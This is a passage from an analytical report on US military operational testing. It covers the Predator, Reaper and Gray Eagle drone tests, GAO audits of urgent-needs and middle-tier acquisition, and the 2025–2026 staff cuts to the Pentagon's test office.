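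The initial operational test, in the summer of 2012, included 1,090 flight hours, about ten times as many as in 2009. In *MQ-1C Gray Eagle*, the test office reported that the satellite link and encryption now worked and that all eight live Hellfires had hit their targets. It judged the unit effective at operating the drone and the system suitable. But the Army had not finished training the unit and had left out basics such as mission planning and reconnaissance. Starting the ground station took 191 steps and up to two hours, and the operators still wore hats and gloves.

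The reliability figures for the Gray Eagle's main parts show how hard it is to trace a fault over time. Each figure is the average number of hours between failures serious enough to abort a system's mission, with the requirement in brackets.

| Part | 2012 test | 2015 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station equipment | 44 (150) | 23 (42) | Met requirement |
| Aircraft | 55 (100) | 67 (63) | Met requirement |
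| Camera | 218 (500) | 1,146 (300) | Met requirement |
| Radar | 97 (500) | 53 (89) | Missed requirement |

The Army lowered all of these requirements between 2012 and 2015. In 2015, the aircraft would have failed the old standard but passed the new one. The ground equipment and the radar failed more often in 2015 than in 2012, though the Army had replaced the ground equipment with a newer type by then.

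There was a case for lowering the reliability requirements. Despite its breakdowns, the system was available for combat 81% of the time in 2012, just above the required 80%, and the office concluded that the modelling behind them had been wrong. But on August 16, 2012, just one day before the initial operational test ended, the Army postponed the reliability requirements to a later test.

The test office's *MQ-1C* reports that in the 2015 test, crews found enemy vehicles in 42 of the 48 mission segments with at least one present. The office saw no progress since 2012 in the Army's tactics for using the drone with other forces, and unit training was again incomplete. The unit did not fly in fog, cloud or rain, because moisture could trigger an engine warning that forced the operators to land. The Army had shortened the procedure for one radio link from 130 steps to 93.

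By 2018 the Army was testing a longer-range version. The test office found that tactics had improved, maintenance was easier and everything but the radar was reliable enough. Soldiers also found the radar hard to operate. The system remained vulnerable to computer attack, as it had been in 2012 and 2015. Nine years after the office first described the health risk of sharing headsets, operators were still sharing them, until the unit bought its own towards the end of the test.

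Within three years, the Army fixed the satellite link and added the missing encryption, the two faults that most limited the drone in 2009. Fixing the headsets and the training took much longer, though neither required new technology. Two of the most worrying results from 2009 can't be tracked after that year, because the later entries give neither a target location error nor a count of procedural mistakes in simulated attacks.

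### The Predator

The Predator seems to support the view that commanders know better than testers when a drone is ready. It began in 1994 as a demonstration project and flew over Bosnia in 1995. The Air Force kept deploying the leftover demonstration aircraft almost continuously, and did not hold the initial operational test until October 2000.

The main part of the test was a week of continuous operations in Nevada with four aircraft and 58 people. Bad weather grounded the aircraft three times and the range was unavailable for another 24 hours, which together cut the flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned. The Predator had wings that seep antifreeze so it can fly through icy cloud, but the local commander banned the wings during the test after the programme office discovered an unsafe flight profile.

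The test office thought the shortened test was still adequate to judge the Predator, and found it neither effective nor suitable. The Air Force required a Predator system to watch a place 400 nautical miles away 75% of the time, not counting bad weather. The results suggested it could do this about 60% of the time, and only with confusing handover procedures that the Air Force had devised just for the test. Errors in target location were about twice the limit. The aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although a single flight was supposed to last at least 20 hours.

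The Air Force's own test agency judged the Predator effective and suitable based on the same test, though with limitations and reliability problems. The test office disagreed about how much the limitations mattered for the missions in the Air Force's requirements document, but it did not dispute the facts.

By then, officers who had used the Predator in combat were praising it. Captain Scott Swanson, an Air Force test pilot who had flown it over Kosovo, told FlightGlobal in 2001 that it gave commanders "great capability". *The Little Predator That Could* (2002), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that it did even better in Afghanistan. Crews of AC-130 gunships could watch Predator video of a target while flying towards it, which let them attack without first circling to get their bearings. One Air Force general had read the test office's verdict and found it "very interesting, because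 it's working well with us". The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and many of the officers it quoted were anonymous, but they described specific uses of the drone.

The same article also contains evidence that supports the testers. At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan theatre, two of them after ice formed on their wings in cloud. The cameras could not produce good images from high altitude, so crews had to fly lower, where ice was more likely. The test office had identified both weaknesses before the war. A commander might still accept such losses, because each aircraft cost about $2.5 million and had nobody on board.

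Both sides could therefore be right. The test office was checking whether the Predator could do everything the Air Force had said it needed, including in poor weather, while a commander in Afghanistan wanted to know whether live video from a fragile drone was better than none. The office itself wrote that the Predator could carry out surveillance when weather and enemy action did not interfere. It attributed the difference between the test and the field to units staying within the drone's known limits and finding ways around many of its faults. For example, AccessWDUN, a local news site, reported in 2002 that crews kept the aircraft on the ground unless the weather was perfect.

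These workarounds were possible because crews could often wait for a clear day and could fly low against an enemy with few ways of shooting down a drone. The test office's list of faults was more useful to a commander than its overall verdict, because those faults would have mattered much more against a stronger enemy or in a campaign that could not wait for the weather.

The verdict also covered only the unarmed surveillance Predator. The test office later noted, in its fiscal 2003 entry, that the 2000 test had used this version. The Air Force first launched Hellfire missiles from the drone in 2001, described the work as experimental, and gave the office no results. In trials reported by the magazine, 12 of 16 missiles hit their targets directly, and the Central Intelligence Agency was soon using armed Predators in Afghanistan. The missiles' success therefore cannot show that the office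 was wrong about the unarmed version.

Testing had little effect on purchases. The Air Force had already bought its planned force of 12 Predator systems when the test office issued its verdict, and it received its hundredth Predator in fiscal 2004. Earlier assessments had made little difference to the design either. Testers had repeatedly identified key shortfalls between 1995 and 2000, and many reappeared in the initial operational test. After that test, however, the Air Force started flying with the antifreeze wings.

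### Timing, adequacy and consequence in the three cases

| | Predator | Reaper | Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment | 1995 | 2007 | 2009 |
| Testing before deployment | Demonstration project under way | No dedicated operational test | 106 hours with the deploying unit |
| Initial operational test | 2000 | 2008 | 2012 |
| Verdict after that test | Neither effective nor suitable | Effective in attack, search role not assessed; suitable | Unit effective at operating it; suitable |

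The Gray Eagle waited longer than the Reaper for its initial operational test, but the timing of its testing was better overall because soldiers had tested it before they took it to war. The length of the wait is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since a short test before deployment can warn the first users of problems that a full test a year later would find too late to help them.

The adequacy of the tests is harder to compare. The 2009 test covered one small unit with more contractors than soldiers and a spare ground station, so its good results might not have carried over to a larger force with less help. The Reaper's 2008 test was much stronger on weapons but left out half of the hunter-killer mission. The Predator's test was cut short but was probably long enough, since a week of testing can reveal that a system falls well below its requirements.

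The verdicts are not fully comparable. The test office held the Predator closely to the Air Force's requirements, but set aside the Reaper's reliability requirement as unrealistic. This was partly justified, because the Predator's breakdowns reduced the time it could spend watching a target, while Reaper crews said that theirs did not affect the mission. Still, an aircraft could pass or fail depending on how strictly the office applied a requirement that the Air Force had written years before. Hits, hours and error distances are therefore a safer guide than the verdicts.

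No similar drone was fully tested before deployment, so the faults alone are not enough to judge the effect of haste. Programmes that followed the ordinary sequence also had serious faults. In fiscal 2004 the test office sent Congress reports on 14 systems approaching full-rate production, and found seven unsuitable and two ineffective. However, the Director at the time linked the problem to early buying, which makes repairs more expensive and leaves troops without an objective account of what their equipment can do.

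The Reaper and the Gray Eagle are the fairest comparison because General Atomics built both, wartime demand rushed both, and they deployed only two years apart. The Army found time for an operational test by using training that the unit needed anyway, so urgency alone does not explain why the Air Force didn't hold one. But the Army had an easier task, because it was sending one small unit that could use its drone for surveillance first and missile attacks later.

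The Army still had to complete the Gray Eagle's initial operational test before its full-rate production decision, planned for April 2013. The Air Force had dropped the full-rate production decision for the newer Reaper, and in 2017 it fielded the aircraft less than a year after its radar failed the operational test.

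## Audits of urgent-needs programmes

The test office reported on the Reaper, the Gray Eagle and the Predator for years, so someone outside the buying organisation eventually assessed them. Most of the equipment troops in Iraq and Afghanistan received through the urgent-needs process was smaller and cheaper, and much of it was probably never on the office's oversight list. The best public evidence on that equipment comes from auditors, mainly at GAO.

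The audits contain strong evidence that the Pentagon often didn't know how well its urgent equipment performed, but much less evidence about how often the equipment failed. The lack of a written assessment doesn't show that equipment failed, since a jammer can save lives for years without anyone formally evaluating it.

### A large system with poor records

GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) identified at least 31 bodies that managed urgent needs or developed equipment to meet them. GAO could give only a minimum figure for the funding, $76.9 billion for fiscal 2005 to 2010, because the Pentagon could not readily supply a total. Depending on their service and the kind of need, troops could send a request to the Joint Staff, their own service, Special Operations Command or the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which dealt with roadside bombs.

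Most urgent requests raised no concerns about testing. Army officials told GAO that about 97% of the Army's requests were for equipment the Army already had, such as armoured vehicles for an artillery unit deploying as infantry. The concerns are about the rest, which included new sensors, jammers and drones.

A year earlier, GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) had examined the joint, Army and Marine Corps processes. Auditors interviewed units in Iraq and tried to track requests through the military's databases, but the records of funding, purchase and delivery were too unreliable. The joint database gave the date someone recorded an event, which could differ from the date it happened. Army policy was to close a request if no news had arrived 120 days after the planned delivery date, so a closed request did not prove that troops had received anything. None of the databases recorded whether the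 equipment worked.

The auditors therefore traced 23 requests individually, 11 of them joint, six from the Army and six from the Marine Corps. They looked for a variety of needs, requests that commanders considered a high priority and cases where two organisations might be doing the same work, so the sample was not random. They also left out most requests that had not yet produced any equipment.

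A sample like this can show how the process goes wrong, but not how often. Immature or complex technology slowed 14 of the 23 cases, but the share among all urgent requests was probably much lower, because simple requests for existing equipment attract little attention.

### Meeting the two-year goal

GAO's 2012 audit, the source for the urgent-needs rules described earlier, used a more systematic sample. The auditors started with 70 joint needs that the Joint Staff had validated between April 2008 and December 2010. They selected all 14 that would cost more than $100 million and 14 of the rest at random, then dropped three. The remaining 25 needs had led to 45 projects, which GAO called initiatives.

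Only 30 of the 45 projects had enough data to show the time from validation to fielding. Of those, 26 had met the two-year goal or were expected to. The 21 projects already fielded took a median of 13 months, which is very fast for military equipment.

These figures make the process look slightly better than it was. Seven of the 26 successes were forecasts, and 19 of the 30 projects had reported delays against their own schedules. If all 15 projects without usable dates missed the goal, the success rate would fall from 87% to 58%. The 13-month median also leaves out the nine unfinished projects, which were expected to take a median of 19 months. Fast projects finish first, so an audit partway through tends to overstate the speed of the process.

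GAO measured how quickly equipment was fielded, not how well it performed. A project counted as fielded once the first units had the equipment, even if it failed the first time they used it.

A useful test can even look like a failure on this measure. JIEDDO tested two detectors for buried bombs that contain little or no metal, and neither met the requirements at first. The Army Research Laboratory fixed one, called Minehound, but could not fix the other as quickly. GAO listed these problems among the causes of a ten-month wait for funding. Without the tests, soldiers might have gone into minefields with detectors that fell short of the requirements.

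So some urgent equipment was tested before it reached troops, and the results mattered. In another example from the 2011 audit, the Air Force was developing a more powerful version of a directed-energy device that the Navy had already built. After testing raised safety concerns, the Air Force concluded that its version would not meet requirements and put off fielding it.

Other tests had to fit the schedule. Testers on one project in the 2012 audit asked for three to four months and got eight weeks. GAO does not report what they left out, so it is unclear whether the shorter test was adequate.

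### Nobody's job to report back

In 2010 the officials running the joint process had no formal way to learn whether the equipment they had sent worked well. The Army assessed the equipment it supplied and shared the results, but these covered Army concerns and did not establish whether the equipment had met the joint need. The Marine Corps was still setting up its own system.

The Joint Staff had tried to require feedback in 2007. According to GAO, the attempt failed partly because nobody would take on the work. The regional commands said that they were busy running wars and that the law made feedback the services' job, while the services said that the commands were the ones using the equipment. Both arguments were reasonable, which may be why the lack of feedback persisted. GAO recommended a formal feedback channel, and the Pentagon agreed.

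The problem also occurred outside the joint process. GAO's 2011 audit treats "tracking", the collection of users' feedback and performance data, as one of six basic steps in meeting an urgent need. About 20 of the bodies GAO examined had some part in tracking, but most tracked only the requests they had handled or the equipment they had developed. The written policies of the Joint Staff, the Navy and Special Operations Command did not cover tracking.

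A mine roller is a set of heavy wheels that a truck pushes ahead of it to set off bombs before the cab reaches them. The Marine Corps was developing one that cost about $85,000, while the Army's cost between $77,000 and $225,000. Officials disagreed about which was more effective, and the Pentagon had never tested them against each other. Both may have worked well, but if one was clearly better, some troops were using the worse one and nobody had the test results to know it.

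For at least one device, it is unclear whether JIEDDO had evidence that it worked before deciding to buy it in large numbers. JIEDDO supplied the device, a ground-penetrating radar mounted on a mine-detection vehicle called the Husky, to find bombs buried under Afghan roads. An official told GAO that delivery had taken 497 days partly because the radar needed testing before that decision. The Pentagon's Inspector General found that JIEDDO had made the decision before determining whether the radar was effective and suitable. GAO reported both accounts in 2010 without reconciling them.

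Feedback seems to have improved later, at least for equipment against roadside bombs. By 2016 Pentagon rules required an assessment of such equipment within three to six months of fielding, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016). The Inspector General found that eight initiatives, costing $112.5 million in total, lacked proper assessments. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that this was eight out of 95. If the other 87 had adequate assessments, the Pentagon's feedback had improved greatly since 2010.

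But the improvement was fragile. The assessments were missing partly because the Army's test command had ended the work of the team that collected data in the war zone on how well the equipment performed. The Joint Staff's director agreed that sponsors should complete their assessments within six months, but the DoD Inspector General (2016) noted that the director did not explain how he would enforce this.

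### Angel Fire

GAO's main example of missing feedback is Angel Fire, a set of cameras carried by aircraft over Iraq. It photographed a wide area and sent the images in nearly real time to troops on the ground, who could also rewind them to see what had happened before an attack. Troops had asked for a system that could spot snipers on rooftops and mortar crews beyond their line of sight, day or night, but Angel Fire worked only in daylight.

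The theatre command endorsed the request in September 2006. By December JIEDDO, which was to pay for the sensors, had concluded that it could not provide night coverage because the infrared sensors were too immature. Officials still arranged about $34.5 million for the project in February 2007, and the daytime version of Angel Fire reached Iraq that September. Further studies confirmed that the infrared images were not sharp enough. Commanders withdrew the request in December 2008, but by March 2009 Angel Fire's four aircraft had still not been moved back to the United States.

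Joint officials told GAO that the service responsible had not tracked how well Angel Fire worked or reported back after the first deployment. GAO concluded that feedback could have prevented spending on equipment that did not meet the need.

JIEDDO knew about Angel Fire's main shortfall nine months before the system reached Iraq, so it didn't need an operational test or a report from the field to discover it. The joint officials lacked evidence on whether daytime coverage alone was worth having. Such evidence would have helped them decide whether to keep the system, improve it or spend the money on something else.

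Some evidence suggests that Angel Fire was worth having, even though it fell short of the request. Zachary (2009), in *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset*, interviewed Colonel Mark Koch, who commanded the unit that flew Angel Fire for much of 2008. Koch said that the unit flew more than 600 missions in seven months and helped Marines work out where several bombs had come from. This was an Air Force article about an officer who had just received a medal for the work, and it does not give the number of attacks that Angel Fire helped to prevent or solve. But the uses it describes are specific and plausible.

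No single system clearly took its place. The Army already had a rival called Constant Hawk, which it preferred, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO's 2012 sample includes a later urgent need for wide-area surveillance, and at least nine organisations worked on it.

The Air Force mounted Gorgon Stare, a later wide-area system with infrared cameras for night use, on Reaper drones. This time testers objected before fielding. In a leaked draft memo, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *All Eyes on Gorgon Stare*, an Air Force test unit reported that the cameras had trouble tracking people by day and vehicles at night, and opposed fielding until the faults were fixed. The Air Force replied that a revised memo took account of fixes already in place. Lieutenant General Larry James, the service's intelligence chief, later called the first version "very successful in Afghanistan",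 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. James was hardly a neutral judge, but the testers' objections had at least reached the programme early enough to be acted on.

### The Navy's untested electronics

The clearest evidence of equipment failing after early fielding is older and comes from outside the urgent-needs process. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) examined the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command, which supplied ships with radios, networks and the software that connects them. The command bought many of these systems in large quantities during low-rate production and installed them before operational testing was complete. The legal limits on low-rate production did not apply to programmes too small to count as major.

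The command had 21 programmes with low-rate production, and in seven of them it had approved more than half of all planned units at that stage. GAO reviewed 14 programmes and examined eight in detail. It reported performance problems in all eight in its summary, but its detailed findings cover only seven because the Navy had not yet installed the eighth system. All seven performed poorly in some way and had trouble working with other systems. Six also had suitability problems, such as poor reliability or inadequate training.

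One was a radio system for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. The command approved the purchase of every planned unit before testing was complete. The radio interfered with other equipment so badly that one ship lost satellite navigation completely. The radio also worked only if the crew shut down an air-search radar. The Navy switched it off the first time a group of ships deployed with it, went back to an older system and left the new one out of use for nine months. By November 2000 the command had installed 78% of the units.

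Another system, which reformatted data for the fleet's Aegis combat system, froze unpredictably and could stay down for up to 12 hours. The command therefore told crews to reset it every two hours instead of once a day.

GAO cannot show from these cases that haste caused the faults, because it chose programmes with large early purchases and did not compare them with similar systems that had waited for testing. Within the group, a system with 21% of its units bought early had the same three types of problem as the radio, which had 100% bought early. Early buying did leave the Navy with more faulty units to repair.

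The head of the command defended the practice, arguing that information technology could become obsolete within 18 months, so a system that waited for full testing might be out of date on arrival. The commander also said that early use produced data that helped engineers fix faults quickly, and that some problems were unavoidable with new systems and worth the risk. Navy headquarters officials added that the fleet would rather have 75% to 80% of a system's capability now than all of it later.

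This defence is somewhat persuasive, since repairing the radio would cost $4.3 million in a $40 million programme, a modest price if most early purchases turn out well. The commander also argued that proven commercial technology was low-risk, but his officials agreed that none of the eight systems was entirely commercial and that all needed realistic testing. He accepted that the command's controls had been inadequate when it made most of these purchases. The test office's Director agreed that crews could learn from using a few early units but thought it risky to buy a large share of the units before testing.

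The commander's explanation for the late tests is harder to defend. Managers postponed operational tests until they expected to pass, because a system that failed could lose funding. Meanwhile, the command approved more low-rate units for six of the eight systems. The fleet's impatience explains why the Navy wanted equipment early, but not why managers delayed the tests. The delays also meant that the systems most likely to fail could spend the longest at sea untested.

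None of these audits can be used to estimate how often urgently fielded equipment failed. The 2010 cases were hand-picked, the 2012 figures concern dates, and the Navy systems came through a different process. The lack of feedback also makes failures hard to count, because a poor device could stay in use with no record of its faults. It also left officials with little evidence for deciding which urgent purchases deserved permanent funding, so good equipment could miss out.

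### What applies to autonomous systems

Few of the systems in these audits were autonomous. The closest to autonomous among the 23 cases from 2010 was probably a guided cargo parachute with an automatic landing mode. The 2012 sample included an uncrewed cargo aircraft for supplying remote bases in Afghanistan.

Drones did, however, account for most of the Pentagon's spending under a special authority for buying equipment needed to prevent combat deaths. The Secretary of Defense used this authority for $170 million of purchases between 2005 and 2009, including $142 million for the Sky Warrior, later called the Gray Eagle. The Army still held an operational test with the first unit before that unit went to Iraq, so the urgent route did not rule out independent testing.

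The organisational problems would apply to an autonomous system as much as to a mine roller. The Joint Staff could not get anyone to accept responsibility for feedback, and that dispute was unrelated to technology. Managers who fear a bad test result have the same motive to postpone the test whether they are buying radios or drones.

The performance findings apply much less to autonomous systems. Knowing that a radio jams a ship's navigation is almost no help in predicting how often a drone will misidentify a target. The Navy's software faults are a closer parallel, but the affected systems passed data between machines and did not have to interpret a battlefield.

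Feedback from troops may also be less useful for autonomous systems. A crew knows when a screen freezes, and Marines knew that Angel Fire could not see at night. But if an autonomous drone searching for vehicles flies over one without recognising it, its operators may never learn the vehicle was there. Commanders could be satisfied with a system that misses a third of its targets. Recorded sensor data can reveal such misses if someone keeps the recordings and has time to check them.

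Assessments of autonomous systems would also have to come sooner than the three to six months that suit a mine roller, because frequent software updates can make the results outdated before they arrive.

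## Audits of the middle-tier route and of the test office itself

The Pentagon also kept poor records on the middle tier, where most programmes do not respond to an emergency. Officials reported 35 active programmes in 2019 and nearly 100 by April 2022, including 15 that cost as much as a major programme. GAO's *Middle-Tier Defense Acquisitions* (2023) examined whether senior officials had reliable enough information to oversee middle-tier programmes.

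Each service's acquisition chief normally decides which programmes use the route. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who sets buying policy for the whole Pentagon, can remove an unsuitable programme from the route and must approve the most expensive programmes in writing. The Under Secretary relies on the services to report how mature each programme's technology is, when the programme will demonstrate its system in operational conditions and when it expects to finish.

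GAO found that the services had supplied inaccurate data. The Under Secretary's office was partly to blame because it had not clearly defined some of what it asked for. Guidance from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University did not always match the law or Pentagon policy. The auditors looked closely at 15 programmes with a combined expected cost of more than $12 billion. They chose these programmes for variety, so the audit cannot show how common the errors were across the route. The Pentagon accepted 25 of the 26 recommendations in full and the other in part, which suggests that officials recognised the problem.

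Poor data make it harder for the test office to choose which middle-tier programmes to supervise. Every programme on the route needs a test strategy or an assessment of test results. Programmes that expect to spend more than $200 million on development, or $920 million on procurement, send theirs to the Under Secretary's office. Smaller programmes have to send only the memo that starts the programme. The test strategy for a small drone may therefore never leave the service that wants to buy it.

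### Starting with immature technology

Engineers grade a technology on a nine-level readiness scale. At level 3 it is a proof of concept, and at level 4 its parts work together in a laboratory. At level 6 a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 7 it has worked in actual operating conditions. GAO's auditors count a technology as mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites, which are hard to test in space.

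GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that 18 of 40 programmes (45%) had entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. The auditors also tracked eight programmes still on the route, seven of which had technology that needed more work before troops could use it.

Most of the 40 programmes are very expensive, so the 45% may not hold for the whole route. A small drone assembled from commercial parts could start with everything at level 7. Among large programmes, the true share may be higher, because 11 have started since 2018 without identifying their critical technologies, the new or unproven ones that a system cannot work without. The Army's XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle once called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, joined the route in 2018. The Army identified its critical technologies seven years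 later, and several turned out to be immature.

Officials intend the middle tier for technology mature enough to prototype or field within five years, not for programmes that mainly develop technology. But Pentagon policy sets no minimum readiness level, and it lets programmes use the middle tier to mature a capability before moving to another route.

One can reasonably argue for starting early, because a rule that everything must already have worked in the field would exclude some of the projects that most need a prototype. GAO offers the F-15EX fighter as a contrast, because it started with technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX updates an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, while an aircraft that has to make its own decisions in flight has no such predecessor. The F-15EX also used the rapid fielding track, which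 Congress reserved for proven technology.

The auditors' solution is to develop immature parts separately and add them to a later version once they work. They recommended that the Pentagon require either this approach or mature technology at the start, and the Pentagon agreed. Few programmes were ready to work this way. Of the 23 large programmes on the route, 14 did not plan a minimum viable product, a first version with just enough capability to be worth fielding.

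### How delays use up test time

Realistic testing comes near the end of a programme because testers need a system that resembles the one troops will receive. Suppose a drone programme plans to spend 36 of its 60 months maturing the technology, 12 putting the parts together and 12 on operational testing. If the technology takes nine months (25%) longer than planned and the deadline stays fixed, testing shrinks from 12 months to three, a 75% cut.

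At 30 missions a month, the testers would fly 90 missions instead of 360. By the rule of three, a test without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 3.3%, instead of 0.8%, at 95% confidence. The testers would also miss most of the year's weather and have little time to check repairs.

Managers can avoid a shorter test by asking for more time, moving the programme to another route or ending it without fielding anything. Most of the troubled middle-tier programmes that GAO describes did one of these things. Two hypersonic missile programmes delayed leaving the middle tier by at least a year. The project to replace the B-52 bomber's engines moved to the ordinary route and is now due to provide an initial capability 14 years after it began. The Navy ended its middle-tier work on another hypersonic missile without delivering a missile.

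In these cases immature technology delayed the weapons, and there is no sign that troops received them untested. A large programme that moves to the ordinary route must still undergo the full initial operational test, though years later than planned.

The auditors found more direct evidence of squeezed schedules among ordinary major programmes. Delays had compressed the steps before the date when the first units should be able to use a weapon. In the past year, eight programmes had put off steps such as initial operational testing or the full-rate production decision without reporting a delay of more than a year in that date. The auditors expect more of these dates to slip. If managers insist on keeping them, testing is one of the few things they can still shorten. The same pressure probably exists on the middle tier, where the five-year limit is stricter, but the auditors did not measure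 how much test time any programme there had lost.

### Cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere, and to dismiss much of its civilian staff. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he also immediately put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and gave contracting officers seven days to end contractor support.

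A Senate committee asked for an audit of the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026, includes these counts of authorised civilian posts. The last row adds totals to GAO's counts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
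| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of these posts within weeks and had recovered to about half the original number by January. Cyber assessment was almost back to its old size, but land warfare, previously the largest area, had five of its 19 posts.

News reports give a higher starting figure. According to Military Times (2026), the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the same totals and adds that 106 of the 126 posts were filled. The figure of 126 also comes from the audit, since Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the audit page for it.

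The table probably leaves out posts in parts of the office that the reorganisation abolished, which could account for the missing 37. Military Times reports that two directorates disappeared. One covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Neither has its own row, though some of their posts may be in the row for space and strategic warfare.

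Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* counts people instead of posts, and gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. The accounts of the audit agree that the office had 30 civilian posts just after the order and 45 later. Military Times dates the increase to September 2025, so the number had not grown further by January. Depending on the starting number of posts used, the office initially lost 66% or 76% of its civilian posts, and later had 51% or 36% of the original number.

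Action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they now covered more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming a drone's radio link. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, the officers had trouble getting data for about two months. Secure office space was also scarcer, which made classified programmes harder to follow.

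The office also lost standing with the services. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly equal to two-star generals, but action officers without supervisory authority took over those roles on top of their own work.

Much of this evidence comes from employees who had lost colleagues and had reason to stress the harm. Still, the staffing figures make their account believable, and the auditors also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

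### A shorter oversight list

The test office's oversight list shrank along with its staff. The list had between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90. That would leave 83, which conflicts with the other evidence. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, compared the lists and reports in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office had marked 251 programmes for operational testing in May and only 152 in the version it issued around the start of August. The removals therefore came after Hegseth's order and account for the fall to 173. POGO's totals are probably lower than GAO's because, for some programmes, the office supervises only live fire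 testing.

Shortening the list reduced the office's work, but its staff fell by a larger proportion. Going by the table, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts and nearly four afterwards, with 173 programmes and 45 posts. If it started with 126 posts, the load almost doubled, from about two programmes per post.

Military Times reports that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to supervise them. Without a number for each reason, it is hard to say how many removals were routine. But programmes finish or end every year, and between fiscal 2021 and 2024 the list never shrank by more than one programme in a year. The size and timing of the fall suggest that the staff cuts caused much of it.

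At least one removal does not look routine. The office stopped supervising operational testing of the XM7, the Army's new infantry rifle, and kept only the rifle's live fire testing on the list. Yet POGO points out that the office had found, in its latest annual report, that the rifle with its electronic sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The Army can still test the rifle with ordinary squads on its own.

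Coverage is especially thin on the middle tier. Military Times reported that in February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, or about 14%. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to supervise more of them. Many of the other 95 or so may be too small or simple to need the office's attention. But the 23 large programmes in GAO's annual assessment generally cost as much as major programmes. With only 15 middle-tier efforts on the list, at least eight of those 23 were missing from it, unless the office counts related programmes as one.

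The action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live fire testing requirements. This is tempting because the rule on low-rate production does not automatically apply there. But the officers had an interest in keeping their office's role, and GAO reported their concern without finding that any service had used the middle tier to avoid testing.

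Military Times notes that the audit also found no confirmed case of a system reaching troops with a fault that testers had missed. GAO warned only of a higher risk. This is weak reassurance after barely a year, since many of the weapons that left the list may not have reached units in large numbers. The cuts also removed some of the people who would have found and recorded such faults.

### The Pentagon's reasons and Congress's response

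Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and inessential work at the test office that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon said the decision would return the office to the oversight role Congress intended and give more power to the services and combatant commands, according to a press release quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

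Most of the saving would have to come from contracts, because 96 civilian salaries cost only a small fraction of $300 million. The office spent much of its money on research centres, universities and a defence contractor, so ending their work could save a lot. But the two-month disruption to test data suggests that the office needed at least some of that work.

The Pentagon's concern about duplication is reasonable, since each service already has an agency that runs operational tests. But the service's testers and the test office reached opposite conclusions about the Predator, and without the test office Congress would have had only the conclusions of the service that was buying the drone.

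Hegseth's order to drop work that the law does not require is a particular threat to oversight of the middle tier, because the office can choose whether to supervise programmes there, whatever they cost. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider requiring some form of oversight for middle-tier and classified programmes.

In November 2025 Hegseth announced wider changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, Military Times reports. This makes sense when troops are in danger because they lack equipment, since a purchase that sometimes fails may still save lives. But it is a poor argument for cutting independent testing, because a fault that testers miss before fielding becomes an operational risk.

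Congress objected to the cuts but did not reverse them. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, it told the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the test office to carry out its legal duties, including resources for research-centre contracts. Senator Warren's office argues that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. Congress also directed the test office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The test office had not submitted that report by May 2026, although it was analysing its workforce and workload by June.

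The dispute then spread to the annual reports, the main public source on drones such as the Reaper and the Gray Eagle. Terrill (2026) wrote in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had pulled all its public reports from its website. POGO found that the Pentagon had removed the links on July 30, 2026, but that the files were still on the site on August 17. The Pentagon called the removal a proactive step to strengthen operational security.

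Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth on August 12. They asked him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts, and to answer 26 questions by August 26. The security argument puzzled them because the reports were already unclassified. By law, a Director who sends Congress a classified or restricted report must also submit an unclassified, unrestricted version.

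Congress could use the fiscal 2027 defence act to change the office's legal duties. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed. By September 18, the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text, according to POGO (2026).

### Testing earlier and in repeated rounds

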